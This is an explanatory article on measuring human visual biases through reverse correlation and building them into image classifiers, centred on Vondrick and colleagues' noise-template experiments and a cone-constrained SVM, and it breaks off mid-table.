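# Transferring Human Visual Biases to Machine Recognition

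## What is a visual bias, and what would it mean to transfer one?

A human visual bias is a systematic tendency in how people recognise images. For example, people rely more on an object's outline than on its surface, and they recognise household objects more easily from familiar viewpoints than from odd ones. Researchers in computer vision and cognitive science have tried to measure these biases and build them into recognisers, which are machine systems that assign images to categories. In an early attempt, *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues estimated people's expectations from their responses to visual noise. They reasoned that images and labels alone do not determine how to recognise things, so the biases of a visual system as good as the human one might be useful starting assumptions for a machine.

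### Why every recogniser needs a bias

Suppose a recogniser must learn to tell cats from elephants using two hundred labelled photographs, in which every cat has a cat's outline and fur and every elephant has an elephant's outline and grey, wrinkled skin. A rule that uses only the outline sorts all two hundred correctly, and so does a rule that uses only the surface. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a picture of a cat's outline filled in with elephant skin. The outline rule labels it "cat" and the surface rule labels it "elephant", and nothing in the training photographs favours either answer. People see a cat, but the standard networks of the time classified it as an elephant.

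Infinitely many functions fit any given set of data perfectly, as *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, and most of them are useless because they only memorise it. A learner therefore needs some other reason to choose one. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias". Gordon and desJardins quote him as defining it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The usual term now is inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its training data equally well.

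In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network with three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. Shape, size and location all predicted the label, and the network learned location. It did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the category. People typically sort these images by shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location in this way, so changing the architecture would have changed what the network learned from the same images.

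More data helps only if the new images distinguish between the rules a network could learn. Cows mostly stand on grass whether a collection has a thousand photographs or a million, and a network that has learned to detect grass instead of cows will fail on a cow on a beach. People know in advance that a picture has an object and a background and that the label belongs to the object. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives this as an example of an inductive bias. It adds that, as a rule of thumb, the smaller the training sample and the harder the problem, the stronger the bias a learner needs, while a large and varied collection supplies much of the same knowledge by itself. If so, human biases ought to help most when images are scarce. They can also do harm, because a learner with too strong a bias fits neither its training data nor new data.

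### The main human visual biases

The tendency with the longest record of experiments is the shape bias, which leads children, by about the age of two, to apply a new name to objects of the same shape. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. According to Scientific American, some of the other objects had the same shape but were a different size or made of cloth or sponge, while others had the same size and texture but a different shape. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of such studies in *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*. Machine-vision researchers later used the term "shape bias" for a score of how often a recogniser goes by shape rather than texture.

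Children seem to learn this bias, at least in part. The number of words a child can say predicts it better than age does, and children whom experimenters taught early to attend to shape later learned nouns faster outside the laboratory. The bias also varies with language. When objects had features that suggested a living thing, such as eyes, two-year-olds learning English still relied on shape, while two-year-olds learning Japanese relied on both shape and texture. Kucker and colleagues take such differences as evidence that children absorb the regularities of their language and surroundings. A "human" bias may therefore be the product of a particular training history.

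People also recognize objects more easily from some viewpoints than from others. Palmer, Rosch and Chase reported in 1981 that people name an object fastest from the views they rate highest, imagine or choose to photograph, which psychologists call canonical views. In *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, Center, Gephart and colleagues (2022) tested detection instead of naming. Twenty people saw objects for about a tenth of a second on average and judged only whether each was intact or scrambled. They were right 86% of the time for typical views and 79% for unusual ones. When the experimenters instead rotated the flat picture, usually by turning it upside down, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Unfamiliarity alone therefore probably does not explain the first result, which also seems to depend on how much of the object's structure a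 view reveals.

People also group the parts of an image, following regularities that the Gestalt psychologists described a century ago. In Max Wertheimer's dot grids of 1923, for example, viewers see rows or columns depending on which dots lie closer together. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* (Johansson and Ulrich, 2024) reports that people usually detect groups based on nearness faster than groups based on similarity. *Grouping in object recognition* (Pelli, Majaj and colleagues, 2009) found hardly any earlier evidence that grouping plays a part in ordinary recognition. To test this, the researchers built letters out of small striped patches and varied how well the patches lined up. Efficiency at identifying the letters was inversely proportional to how much the strokes wiggled, regardless of how the wiggle was produced. The experiment had only two observers,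 one of them an author.

At very short exposures, people tend to rely on coarse structure more than fine detail. *From Blobs to Boundary Edges* (Schyns and Oliva, 1994) used hybrid images that combine the blurry layout of one scene, such as a city, with the fine edges of another, such as a highway. After 30 milliseconds people matched the hybrid to the city, and after 150 milliseconds to the highway. Later experiments in *Coarse blobs or fine edges?* (Oliva and Schyns, 1997) suggest that this order is not fixed, and that people take in several scales at once and use whichever one is informative for the task. A machine that always favoured coarse structure would therefore copy only part of how people use scale.

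People see objects that are not there, such as faces in clouds and animals in rock formations. This is called pareidolia, and *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* describes it as universal. Gosselin and Schyns used it to measure observers' internal representations in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003). They showed observers only white noise, but the observers firmly believed that they saw a letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in the other. Since the noise had no structure, any consistent pattern in the answers had to come from the observers.

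### Bias, random error and prejudice

A visual bias pushes a person's answers the same way each time, so averaging over many trials makes it easier to see. Random errors, such as calling a blurred bus a "car" on one trial and a "lorry" on the next with no pattern, average out.

A bias need not be a fault. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) adopts the philosopher Thomas Kelly's view that a bias is the breaking of some relevant symmetry, as with a biased coin. It sorts what people call "AI bias" into regular errors in representing the world, unequal treatment of different groups, and departures from an ideal way of reasoning. Racial and gender bias are normally cases of unequal treatment. Inductive bias is too, in an abstract sense, but the learner treats competing generalisations unequally rather than people. A preference for outlines harms no one, and its usefulness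 depends on the task. It helps in recognising a cat in odd lighting but gets in the way when sorting fabrics. Visual preferences and social prejudices are harder to separate in practice, because a method that copies people's judgements wholesale can copy their prejudices too.

### Where a human bias can enter a machine

A recogniser can be thought of as turning an image into a list of numbers, called its feature space, and then using those numbers to decide what the image shows. Engineers used to design these numbers by hand, for instance to record which way edges run in each part of the picture. A deep network learns them instead. It passes the image through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts each layer's numerical settings until the outputs match the labels.

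The simplest way to choose a category is with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. A deep network needs many images to learn good features, so researchers often pretrain it, meaning they first train it on a large general collection such as ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs. They can then fine-tune the network by continuing the training on a smaller set of images for their task, or leave it unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its features.

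The example of cats and elephants shows where a human bias could enter. Suppose the feature space has two numbers, $s$ for outline and $t$ for surface, each $+1$ when cat-like and $-1$ when elephant-like. The classifier computes $w_s s + w_t t$ and answers "cat" if the total is positive. In the training photographs $s$ and $t$ always agree, so any weights with $w_s + w_t > 0$ sort them perfectly. For the cat in elephant skin the total is $w_s - w_t$, and the photographs don't determine its sign. A common inductive bias is to take the smallest weights that separate the categories by a fixed margin, here $w_s + w_t \geq 1$. Each weight is then one half, and the total for the cat in elephant skin is zero, which favors neither category.

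One remedy is to change the decision rule by requiring the pair of weights to point within 30 degrees of the direction $(1, 0)$, which stands for outline alone. Equal weights point 45 degrees away from it, so they are no longer allowed. $w_s$ has to exceed $w_t$, and the answer becomes "cat". Vondrick and colleagues used a constraint of this kind, with a direction they had estimated from people's responses.

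A bias can also be transferred through the internal representation. If we double the outline number, so that $s$ is $+2$ or $-2$, and keep the learner the same, the smallest adequate weights become $2/5$ for outline and $1/5$ for surface. The total for the odd picture is then $4/5 - 1/5 = 3/5$, so the answer is "cat" again. The equivalent in a real network is to rearrange the features so that the differences that matter to people are larger.

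One can also keep the original features and learner and change the images. If the training set includes some cats in elephant skin and some furry elephants, labeled by outline, the weights must also satisfy $w_s - w_t \geq 1$. The smallest weights that do are $w_s = 1$ and $w_t = 0$, so the classifier ignores surface without being explicitly programmed to.

These routes overlap in a deep network, because training on new images also changes the features it learns. But they require different information about people. Constraining the decision rule requires knowing what people expect a category to look like, while reshaping the features requires a record of what people find similar or different. Changing the images may require no human judgements, only a good guess about what in human visual experience produced the bias.

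### What would count as success

The most direct way to check a transfer is to test whether the machine now shows the bias, as the image of a cat with elephant skin does. A more demanding test is whether the machine makes the same mistakes as people. Researchers can measure this by checking whether the two get the same images wrong more often than expected from their accuracies alone. A practical test is whether the machine has become more accurate, especially on images unlike those it trained on.

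A recogniser can pass one of these tests and fail another. All three remedies above produce a preference for outline, but none changes the score on ordinary photographs of cats and elephants, which was already perfect. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) notes that altered training images can increase a network's preference for shape, but treats the differences in how networks and people handle texture and viewpoint as signs that the networks lack some underlying component. If so, training could give a network the preference without supplying the component.

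A network can match or exceed human accuracy without making human-like errors. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, compared people and networks on the same 16 categories under twelve kinds of image distortion. They looked for lopsided confusions, as when a system often takes dogs for cats but seldom cats for dogs. People had such confusions in 71% of category pairs, against 54% for the networks, but where confusions were lopsided, the gap between the two directions was over three times as large for the networks. People's mistakes were spread thinly, while the networks tended to mistake many different things for the same few categories. Three standard networks differed from people in this way even though their accuracy was not significantly different. Networks trained on one kind of distorted image,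 or on a mixture of noisy ones, were more accurate than people, but their mistakes still lacked the broad human spread. This may be partly because they made fewer mistakes.

It is also not obvious that human mistakes are worth having. A machine that reproduced people's answers exactly could never do better than people, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that in some fields, such as medicine, the aim may be to improve on human performance. But a scientist who wants a model of human vision needs it to make the same mistakes people do, and extra accuracy may even count against the model.

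Passing a test also doesn't show why a model passed. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that families of vision models typically differ in training objective, architecture, data and size at once, so comparing them can't show which difference made one family more human-like. A cleaner experiment trains the same recogniser twice, with and without the human-derived constraint. Even then, any extra constraint might have produced the gain, so it is worth training a third version with an arbitrary constraint of the same strength.

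## Can a person's bias be read out of their responses to noise?

A human bias has to be measured before it can be built into a machine. Asking people directly does not help much, because few can say exactly what they look for in a car or a face. Psychologists instead show people many samples of random noise and record when they report seeing the object. The average of the noise that drew a "yes" is called a classification image. It estimates the person's template, the direction in pixel space that represents what they expect the category to look like.

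The method began in studies of hearing. Ahumada and Lovell asked listeners whether they could hear a tone in a noisy signal, and researchers later did the same with pictures (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023, *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*). The wider family of methods is called reverse correlation because the experimenter works backwards from the response to whatever in the stimulus produced it.

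### The four averages

Suppose an observer has to tell picture A, which contains a chair, from picture B, which doesn't. On each trial the experimenter picks one of the two, adds fresh noise to every pixel and asks which it was. Most answers are right, but sometimes the noise makes B look like A, or the reverse.

The experimenter then sorts the trials into four piles, according to which picture was there and what the observer answered, and averages the noisy images in each pile. Write $\mu_{XY}$ for the average over trials where the picture was X and the answer was Y. The usual estimate of the template, as Vondrick and colleagues give it, is

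$$\hat{c} = (\mu_{AA} + \mu_{BA}) - (\mu_{AB} + \mu_{BB})$$

The first bracket covers the trials on which the observer answered "A" and the second those on which the observer answered "B". Each bracket contains picture A once and picture B once, so the pictures cancel and only averaged noise remains. Extra brightness pushed the observer towards "A" where the result is bright and towards "B" where it is dark. The observer paid no attention to areas where the result is close to zero.

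If the experimenter shows only noise, two groups of images, sorted by the person's answer, are enough. The estimate of the person's bias is the mean of the "yes" images minus the mean of the "no" images.

### Why averaging recovers the template

Let $x$ be a noise image, written as a list of $d$ pixel values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $c$ be the observer's template, scaled to length 1. A linear observer works like a linear classifier with the template as its weights, and says "yes" if

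$$c \cdot x + e > t$$

Here $t$ is the observer's threshold and $e$ is internal noise, such as a lapse of attention.

Now split the image into two parts, $x = uc + r$. The number $u = c \cdot x$ measures how strongly the image resembles the template, and $r$ is everything else, at right angles to $c$. For Gaussian noise of this kind, $u$ and $r$ are statistically independent. The answer depends on $u$ but not on $r$, so $r$ averages to zero on "yes" trials and on "no" trials alike. $u$ is higher on average when the answer is "yes". Therefore

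$$E[x \mid \text{yes}] - E[x \mid \text{no}] = k\,c, \qquad k > 0$$

The difference points in the same direction as the template. The observer's threshold and internal noise change only its length $k$, which is about 1.6 for an observer who has no internal noise and says "yes" half the time. A cautious or inattentive person therefore produces the same pattern, though it may take more trials to see it.

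Suppose, for example, that the image has four pixels and the observer wants the left column bright and the right column dark, so the template is $(½, -½, ½, -½)$, reading row by row from the top left. Noise of $(0.9, -0.2, 0.4, 0.3)$ gives a total of $0.6$, and the observer answers "yes". Noise of $(-0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1)$ gives $-0.7$, and the observer answers "no". The "yes" image had a bright pixel at the bottom right, where the observer wanted a dark one, but such mismatches average out over many trials. Each pixel of the estimate tends towards $0.8$ or $-0.8$, and is typically off by about 0.18 after 100 trials and about 0.018 after 10,000.

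Real images have far more pixels, and every extra pixel adds some sampling error. For an observer with no internal noise who says "yes" half the time, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true template is roughly

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + 4(d-1)/n}}$$

after $n$ trials. It is 1 when the two point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

| Trials | 4 pixels | 2,500 pixels |
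|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The derivation requires the noise values to be independent of one another. *Structure from Noise* (2025) examines the same effect as a hazard in structural biology, where researchers use templates to pick out particles from very noisy images. If they pick from pure noise and average what they picked, they get their own template back. If the noise values are correlated, they get the template reshaped by those correlations. Psychologists use this effect deliberately to recover an unknown template, so they have to choose uncorrelated noise or correct for the correlations.

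### Letters and faces that were not there

Using pure noise is the strictest version of the method, because no picture is present to suggest an answer. Gosselin and Schyns did this for the letter S in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*. Each observer completed 20,000 trials, according to Roop and colleagues, and every observer's average contained a clear S. The table suggests why they needed so many trials, and real observers are less consistent than the ideal one it describes. Experiments like this can take weeks per person, so they usually have fewer than five participants.

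Gosselin and Schyns also smoothed their averages, which removes fine speckle and makes the letter easier to see. But smoothing assumes that the observer's template has no fine detail, so the soft edges of the resulting S are not evidence that people imagine letters with soft edges.

Roop and colleagues tried to use fewer trials by making a different assumption, that a template is the sum of a few smooth waves. They took the same difference of averages, but computed it for the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel, and set all but the strongest waves to zero. For a simulated observer looking for an S in a 50-by-50-pixel grid, this gave as good an estimate from 1,000 trials as plain averaging gave from 10,000. But when the hidden template was a single dot, another method did better, presumably because a dot takes many waves to build. So the method has its own inductive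 bias, and it works well when the person's template fits that bias.

Simulated observers have a linear template but people may not, so Roop and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which five people each looked for faces in about 10,500 noise images that contained none. They estimated a template from part of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest. For one participant, plain averaging predicted 56% of answers correctly and the wave method predicted 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect is real, but it leaves most of the person's behaviour unexplained. Some of the remainder must be random error, and some may reflect expectations that no single template can express, as when a person would accept either a large face or a small one.

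### Drawing the noise in a feature space

An S is a simple target, but pixel noise almost never looks like a more complex object such as a car. Even a good pixel template for "car" would be of little use to a recogniser that works with features. Vondrick and colleagues dealt with both problems by sampling the noise in the recogniser's feature space.

One such space was HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a hand-designed description that records which way edges run in each part of an image. The other was the last convolutional layer of a deep network trained on ImageNet. For each space, they drew a list of independent random numbers, treated it as an image's features, and ran an inversion algorithm to construct a picture to match. The pictures still look like noise, but neighbouring pixels form smudges and edges, which gives people something to interpret.

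The researchers made 150,000 of these pictures and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each one showed a given object, such as a car. Workers saw every picture at three sizes because its scale affected what people saw in it. They earned ten cents per hundred pictures, or $150 for the whole set. The researchers occasionally inserted easy examples with known answers and kept only the work of people who did well above chance on them. They left these examples out of the final calculation. In their reply to reviewers, Vondrick and colleagues said that roughly 20% of answers were "yes" on average, with large differences between workers and objects.

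The template is again the mean of the "yes" samples minus the mean of the "no" samples, but the averages are over lists of features rather than pictures, so the template can be used directly as the weights of a linear classifier. Inverting the template turns it into an image. The car template shows a blurred vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky, so it includes some of the setting in which people expect a car. The television template shows a rectangle, and the fire hydrant template shows a red hydrant with an arm on each side.

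Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues also published a shorter account of the project, *Acquiring Visual Classifiers from Human Imagination*, which used 100,000 samples and described the work as a first step towards "printing visual classifiers from the human mind". The full paper more modestly describes it as estimating biases. That description is better because a single linear template is at most a first approximation to whatever people do when they recognise a car.

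### Recognising photographs without any training photographs

If the templates capture something true about objects, they should help recognize those objects in real photographs. To test this, the researchers used the templates as linear classifiers to score every photograph in the validation set of PASCAL VOC 2011, a standard collection for testing object recognition. PASCAL has no photographs of fire hydrants, so they added 63 from Flickr.

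They measured success by average precision. The classifier ranked all the photographs from most to least car-like. At each real car in the ranking, they calculated what share of the photographs up to and including that one were cars, then averaged these shares. If the only two cars rank first and fourth, the shares are 1 and ½ and the average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the percentage of cars in the collection.

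| Average precision (%) | Car | Person | Television | Bottle | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template in network features | 27.5 | 65.6 | 23.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Template in HOG features | 22.9 | 45.5 | 27.0 | 15.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance | 7.3 | 32.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

These figures, from Vondrick and colleagues, are far too low for a usable recogniser, but most are well above chance even though the classifiers were built without labelled photographs. The television template in HOG features scores about ten times chance. The bottle template in network features barely beats chance, apparently because it responds more strongly to blue objects. HOG does better on bottles, perhaps because it describes edges and could not capture a misleading colour.

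The mistakes are also what one would expect from a system that captures the rough outline and colour of an object and little else. The car template also retrieves buses, and the classifiers confuse bottles with people, who are likewise tall and narrow. The person template is biased towards people standing upright, and the hydrant template often picks out people in red clothes. One reviewer was unimpressed, remarking that cars are obviously horizontal, pedestrians vertical and hydrants reddish. The objection is fair with regard to new insight into human vision, but it matters less for the transfer of a bias, because a machine may lack even an obvious expectation.

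Other reviewers doubted the practical value, since labelling so much noise takes far more work than collecting a few photographs. The method makes most sense where there are no photographs to collect, with underwater scenes and outer space given as examples in the shorter account. The researchers tested it on common objects, however, because those are easy to score. They also used the templates to steer a classifier trained on a few real examples.

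### Did the templates come from people or from a dataset?

Vondrick and colleagues argued that their templates inherit the biases of human vision rather than those of a photograph collection, because no one labelled photographs to make them. A reviewer replied that noise drawn in a feature space is itself a synthetic dataset, and a stranger one than any set of photographs. Vondrick and colleagues conceded that it could be seen that way, but said that the bias in such a dataset comes from the human visual system. They added that real photographs would have primed the workers and hidden their expectations.

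The derivation above helps show that the information about which direction means "car" came from the workers. If one shuffled the answers at random among the noise pictures, the "yes" and "no" averages would be the same apart from sampling error, so the template would vanish, whatever the features or inversion algorithm.

The workers saw pictures, but the template is in feature space. Suppose for simplicity that the inversion is linear, so that features $x$ become the picture $Mx$, and that a worker compares this picture with a pixel template $g$. The answer depends on $g \cdot (Mx)$, which equals $(M^{\top}g) \cdot x$. Averaging therefore recovers $M^{\top}g$, which reflects both the worker's expectation and the inverter. If a feature appears only faintly in the inverted pictures, the workers can hardly respond to it, and the template will give it little weight. Many pictures also fit the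 same features about equally well, and the inverter's method of selecting one acts as an additional prior.

How well a template works on photographs depends on the features. A network trained on ImageNet, a large dataset, learns features in which simple directions separate many kinds of object, so the workers' responses only had to give roughly the right direction.

Vondrick and colleagues acknowledged this and offered two replies. First, HOG features involve no training, and the HOG templates also beat chance. Second, fire hydrants were not among the network's training categories, yet the network template for hydrants scored 5.9% against a chance level of 0.3%. Each reply addresses a gap in the other, but the evidence is weaker where both apply. The hydrant template in HOG features, the only case that combines untrained features with a category new to the network, scored 0.8%. Much of the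 success with hydrants probably came from colour, since the network's features include it and workers evidently expect hydrants to be red. These results suggest that the expectations came from people but were expressed largely in features learned from a dataset.

### The same test on a machine

An estimated template can sometimes be checked against the true one in a machine, but not in a person. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a million images of pixel noise to several classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and averaged the noise images that each classifier assigned to each digit.

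For a small convolutional network that classified 99.2% of real digits correctly, the noise averages for 0 to 7 looked like those digits. The network classified most of the noise as 8, which may be because an 8 shares many strokes with other digits. Borji and Lin then used the averages as templates, assigning each test digit to the one it matched best. This was right 25.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the templates captured only a small part of what the network had learned.

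They did the same with logistic regression, a linear classifier whose weights can be inspected. Its averages did not look like digits, but they classified 47.6% of digits correctly, nearly twice as many as the network's more lifelike averages. A noise template that resembles an object is therefore not necessarily a better classifier, which is a reason to trust the average-precision scores of the human templates more than the pictures of cars and hydrants. The classifier's actual weights classified 83.8% of digits correctly, so averaging lost a good deal of accuracy even with a linear observer and a million trials. Part of the loss may come from the ten-way choice, since whether noise counts as a 3 also depends on the weights for the other nine digits.

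The method did worse with more varied images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the templates had no recognisable shape and classified 23.7% of images correctly. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the best result was 0.18%, against 0.1% for guessing. That network assigned no noise images to 564 of the categories. Borji and Lin thought a million samples were too few, and they had also used much smaller images than the networks were trained on. But a linear template suits digits, which are always centred and roughly the same size, much better than dogs, which can face either way and be anywhere in the picture. The human templates for cars and people presumably have the same limitation.

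### Whose expectations?

A template averaged over many workers doesn't describe any particular worker's bias. If half of them expect a red ball and half expect a brown one, the average is somewhere between the two, which none of them expected.

Vondrick and colleagues asked workers to find sports balls in network-feature noise, then made separate templates for India and the United States. The Indian template showed a red ball and the American one a brown or orange ball. The researchers suggest that the colours reflect each country's most popular sports, since cricket balls are red, American footballs brown and basketballs orange. Both groups judged noise from the same distribution, so the noise cannot explain the difference. The researchers also note that photographs would have hidden it, because people in both countries would recognise a cricket ball and a basketball.

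The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two pictures, with no statistical test of whether two random groups of workers would have differed as much. The result may also have more to do with words than with vision, since people in Mumbai and Chicago may take "sports ball" to mean different things. A recogniser built from either template would inherit the local meaning along with any visual bias.

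Showing that a difference between people is real requires knowing how much one person's template varies from day to day. *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces* collected data in two sessions, which makes it possible to test whether a person's two templates resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Seven people judged noisy versions of Mooney faces, which are stark two-tone images, shown upright and upside down. The researchers dropped one person who did not finish. The other six each completed 4,000 trials, half of them in a second session about three days later.

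Roop and colleagues mention that psychologists have also used the method to picture what people take to be a "male" or "female" face and to study impressions of trustworthiness. Whether a photograph contains a car is a matter of fact, but a face can't show whether its owner is trustworthy, so the average can only portray the assumptions of the people who made the judgements. If they associate trust with one sex or ethnic group, the template will include that association, and a machine that used the template on real people would apply the stereotype.

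Experiments on faces often add the noise to a photograph of a face rather than a blank screen. This makes people say "yes" more often and reduces the number of trials needed, but it also makes the result depend on the face the experimenter started with. Everyone's "trustworthy face" will resemble that face, and the method will miss any expectation of a quite different one.

### Other ways to draw out what people expect

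Averaging gives one template per category, which is a poor summary when people accept several different versions of a thing. Markov chain Monte Carlo with people instead uses participants' choices to steer a random walk through possible images. Each participant sees the current image and a slightly altered one and picks the better example of a category, such as a ball. The chosen image becomes the current one, and the process repeats.

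The walk works because of a balance. Let $p(x)$ be how strongly the person associates image $x$ with the category, and suppose they choose $x'$ over $x$ with probability $p(x')/(p(x) + p(x'))$. If the walk visits each image in proportion to $p$, then moves from $x$ to $x'$ happen at a rate proportional to

$$p(x) \cdot \frac{p(x')}{p(x) + p(x')}$$

This expression stays the same when $x$ and $x'$ are swapped, so moves in the two directions cancel out and the proportions hold steady. In the long run, the walk visits images in proportion to how well they fit the person's idea of the category. If someone accepts both red and brown balls, the walk would visit both and seldom stop in between. The weak point is the assumed choice rule, because if a person nearly always picks the slightly better image, the walk will exaggerate their favourites.

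Serial reproduction works like the game of telephone. One person sees an image briefly and reproduces it from memory, the next person does the same with that reproduction, and so on. If each person shifts what they saw 10% of the way towards what they expect, the tenth copy is 65% of the way there and the twentieth is 88%. A bias too small to notice in one person therefore becomes easy to see after twenty. But the chain also accumulates every other consistent distortion, including slips of the hand, and it mixes the expectations of everyone who took part.

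A third approach draws the noise from a more convenient space than pixels. *Time^2* (2026) points out that reverse correlation can sample any feature space, including the features of a deep network. The paper also covers noise that changes from moment to moment, which reveals when a person or a brain area uses a feature as well as where the feature is. The input space of a modern image generator is especially compact, because the generator turns a short list of numbers into a convincing picture. By the formula given earlier, a template estimated from 1,000 trials has a cosine of about 0.45 with the true template if the noise consists of 2,500 independent pixels, and about 0.96 if it consists of 50 numbers.

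Fewer responses are needed because of the data that shaped the space. Borji and Lin found this when they replaced plain noise with the output of a network they had trained briefly to reproduce digits. About a hundred images were then enough to produce a classification image, whereas with plain noise the averages began to look like digits only after around ten thousand. But the new noise already contained faint digits. An experimenter who used a generator trained on photographs would likewise get a sharp picture of a car from few answers, and would find it hard to say how much of the car came from the person.

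## Does building the human template into a classifier help it learn?

A template averaged from people's responses to noise is a poor recogniser by itself, but it might help a classifier learn from only a few photographs. Vondrick and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on one or five photographs of an object, with and without a rule that kept their weights close to the human template.

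### Keeping the weights close to the template

They used a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two categories by the widest possible gap. Each training image has a list of features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for "car" and $-1$ for "not car". The SVM gives an image the score $w \cdot x + b$ and tries to score every car at $+1$ or above and everything else at $-1$ or below. The gap between those two boundaries is $2/|w|$ wide, so the widest gap goes with the smallest weights. If no weights can meet every demand, the SVM pays a penalty $\xi_i$ for each shortfall. It solves

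$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\; |w|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1 - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \geq 0$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a shortfall matters compared with a wide gap.

Vondrick and colleagues added an orientation constraint:

$$\frac{w \cdot c}{|w|} \geq \theta$$

Here $c$ is the human template, scaled to length 1. The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the template, so $\theta$ is also a cosine, although the symbol usually stands for an angle. A limit of 30° means $\theta \approx 0.87$. One of the experiments uses $\theta \approx 0.75$, which allows angles up to about 41°.

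The constraint's parameter $\theta$ sets how far the photographs can move the classifier's weights from the template's direction. At $\theta = -1$, the constraint excludes nothing, so the classifier is an ordinary SVM. At $\theta = 1$, the weights must point exactly along the template, and the photographs can change only the weights' length and the threshold $b$. Neither affects how the classifier ranks images, so its average precision is the same as the template's.

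The ratio in the constraint looks awkward to optimise, but for positive $\theta$ it can be rearranged as

$$|w| \leq \frac{w \cdot c}{\theta}$$

The weights that satisfy this constraint form a cone around the template. The cone is convex, meaning that any average of two allowed weight vectors is also allowed. If $w$ and $v$ are in the cone, the length of their sum is at most $|w| + |v|$, which is at most $(w + v) \cdot c / \theta$, so the sum is in the cone too. The average is half the sum, so it points the same way and is also in the cone. A solver can handle the constraint as two standard ones, $|w| \leq \alpha$ and $\alpha \leq w \cdot c / \theta$, where $\alpha$ is an extra variable. The whole problem is then a convex conic program, for which off-the-shelf software finds the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum.

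### An example in two dimensions

Suppose one feature measures how long and low an outline is, and the other measures how green the surroundings are. People expect cars to be long and low and don't care about greenery, so the template is $(1, 0)$. The training set has one photograph of a car on a lawn, with features $(0.50, 0.87)$, and one of something else, with features $(-0.50, -0.87)$.

An ordinary SVM learns $w = (0.50, 0.87)$. That direction is 60° from the template, because in these two photographs the lawn happens to distinguish the car better than its shape does. Requiring the weights to lie within 30° of the template rules this solution out. Weights at an angle $\phi$ from the template need a length of $1/\cos(60° - \phi)$ to give the two photographs scores of $+1$ and $-1$. Within the cone, that length is smallest at the edge, where $\phi = 30°$, so the solution is $w = (1.00,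 0.58)$.

Both classifiers label both training photographs correctly, though the constrained one's gap is about 13% narrower. They disagree about a car on bare tarmac, with features $(1, -1)$. The ordinary SVM gives it a score of $-0.37$ and rejects it, while the constrained one gives it $+0.42$ and accepts it.

### Why constrain only the direction?

An older way to use a template is to replace $|w|^2$ in the SVM with $|w - c|^2$, which pulls the weights towards the template like a spring. Aytar and Zisserman, in *Tabula Rasa* (2011), multiplied the template by an adjustable strength $\Gamma$ and expanded the penalty:

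$$|w - \Gamma c|^2 = |w|^2 - 2\Gamma |w| \cos\phi + \Gamma^2$$

The middle term rewards both a small angle and long weights. For a given angle of less than 90°, the penalty is smallest when $|w| = \Gamma\cos\phi$, so it favours a particular length as well as a direction, which interferes with the search for the widest gap. When Aytar and Zisserman trained on a single positive example, this penalty produced weights almost ten times as long as an ordinary SVM's.

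The orientation constraint uses only the noise template's direction. A preferred length would be arbitrary, because the template's length reflects people's thresholds and internal noise rather than how far apart cars and other objects lie in feature space.

The cone constraint that Vondrick and colleagues use already appears in Epshteyn and DeJong's 2005 paper, *Rotational Prior Knowledge for SVMs*. Vondrick and colleagues cite that paper for sign constraints, which fix only whether a weight is positive or negative, and describe their own constraint as an extension of these. Epshteyn and DeJong approximated the cone with flat planes and used it to sort newsgroup posts by topic. They built their template from WordNet, a database of relations between words, based on how many steps separated each word from the names of the two newsgroups. With few training posts, their method reduced errors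 by up to 25%. Vondrick and colleagues added an exact cone and a template from human vision.

### How strict is a 30° cone?

In two dimensions, a sixth of all directions lie within 30° of the template. The share shrinks rapidly as the number of features $n$ grows. Cook (2023), in *Area and volume of hypersphere cap*, gives a formula for the area of a cap on a sphere in any number of dimensions, from which the share of directions within an angle $\phi$ is

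$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\sin^2\phi}\!\left(\tfrac{n-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $I$ is the incomplete beta function, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Number of features | Directions within 30° | Directions within 41° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
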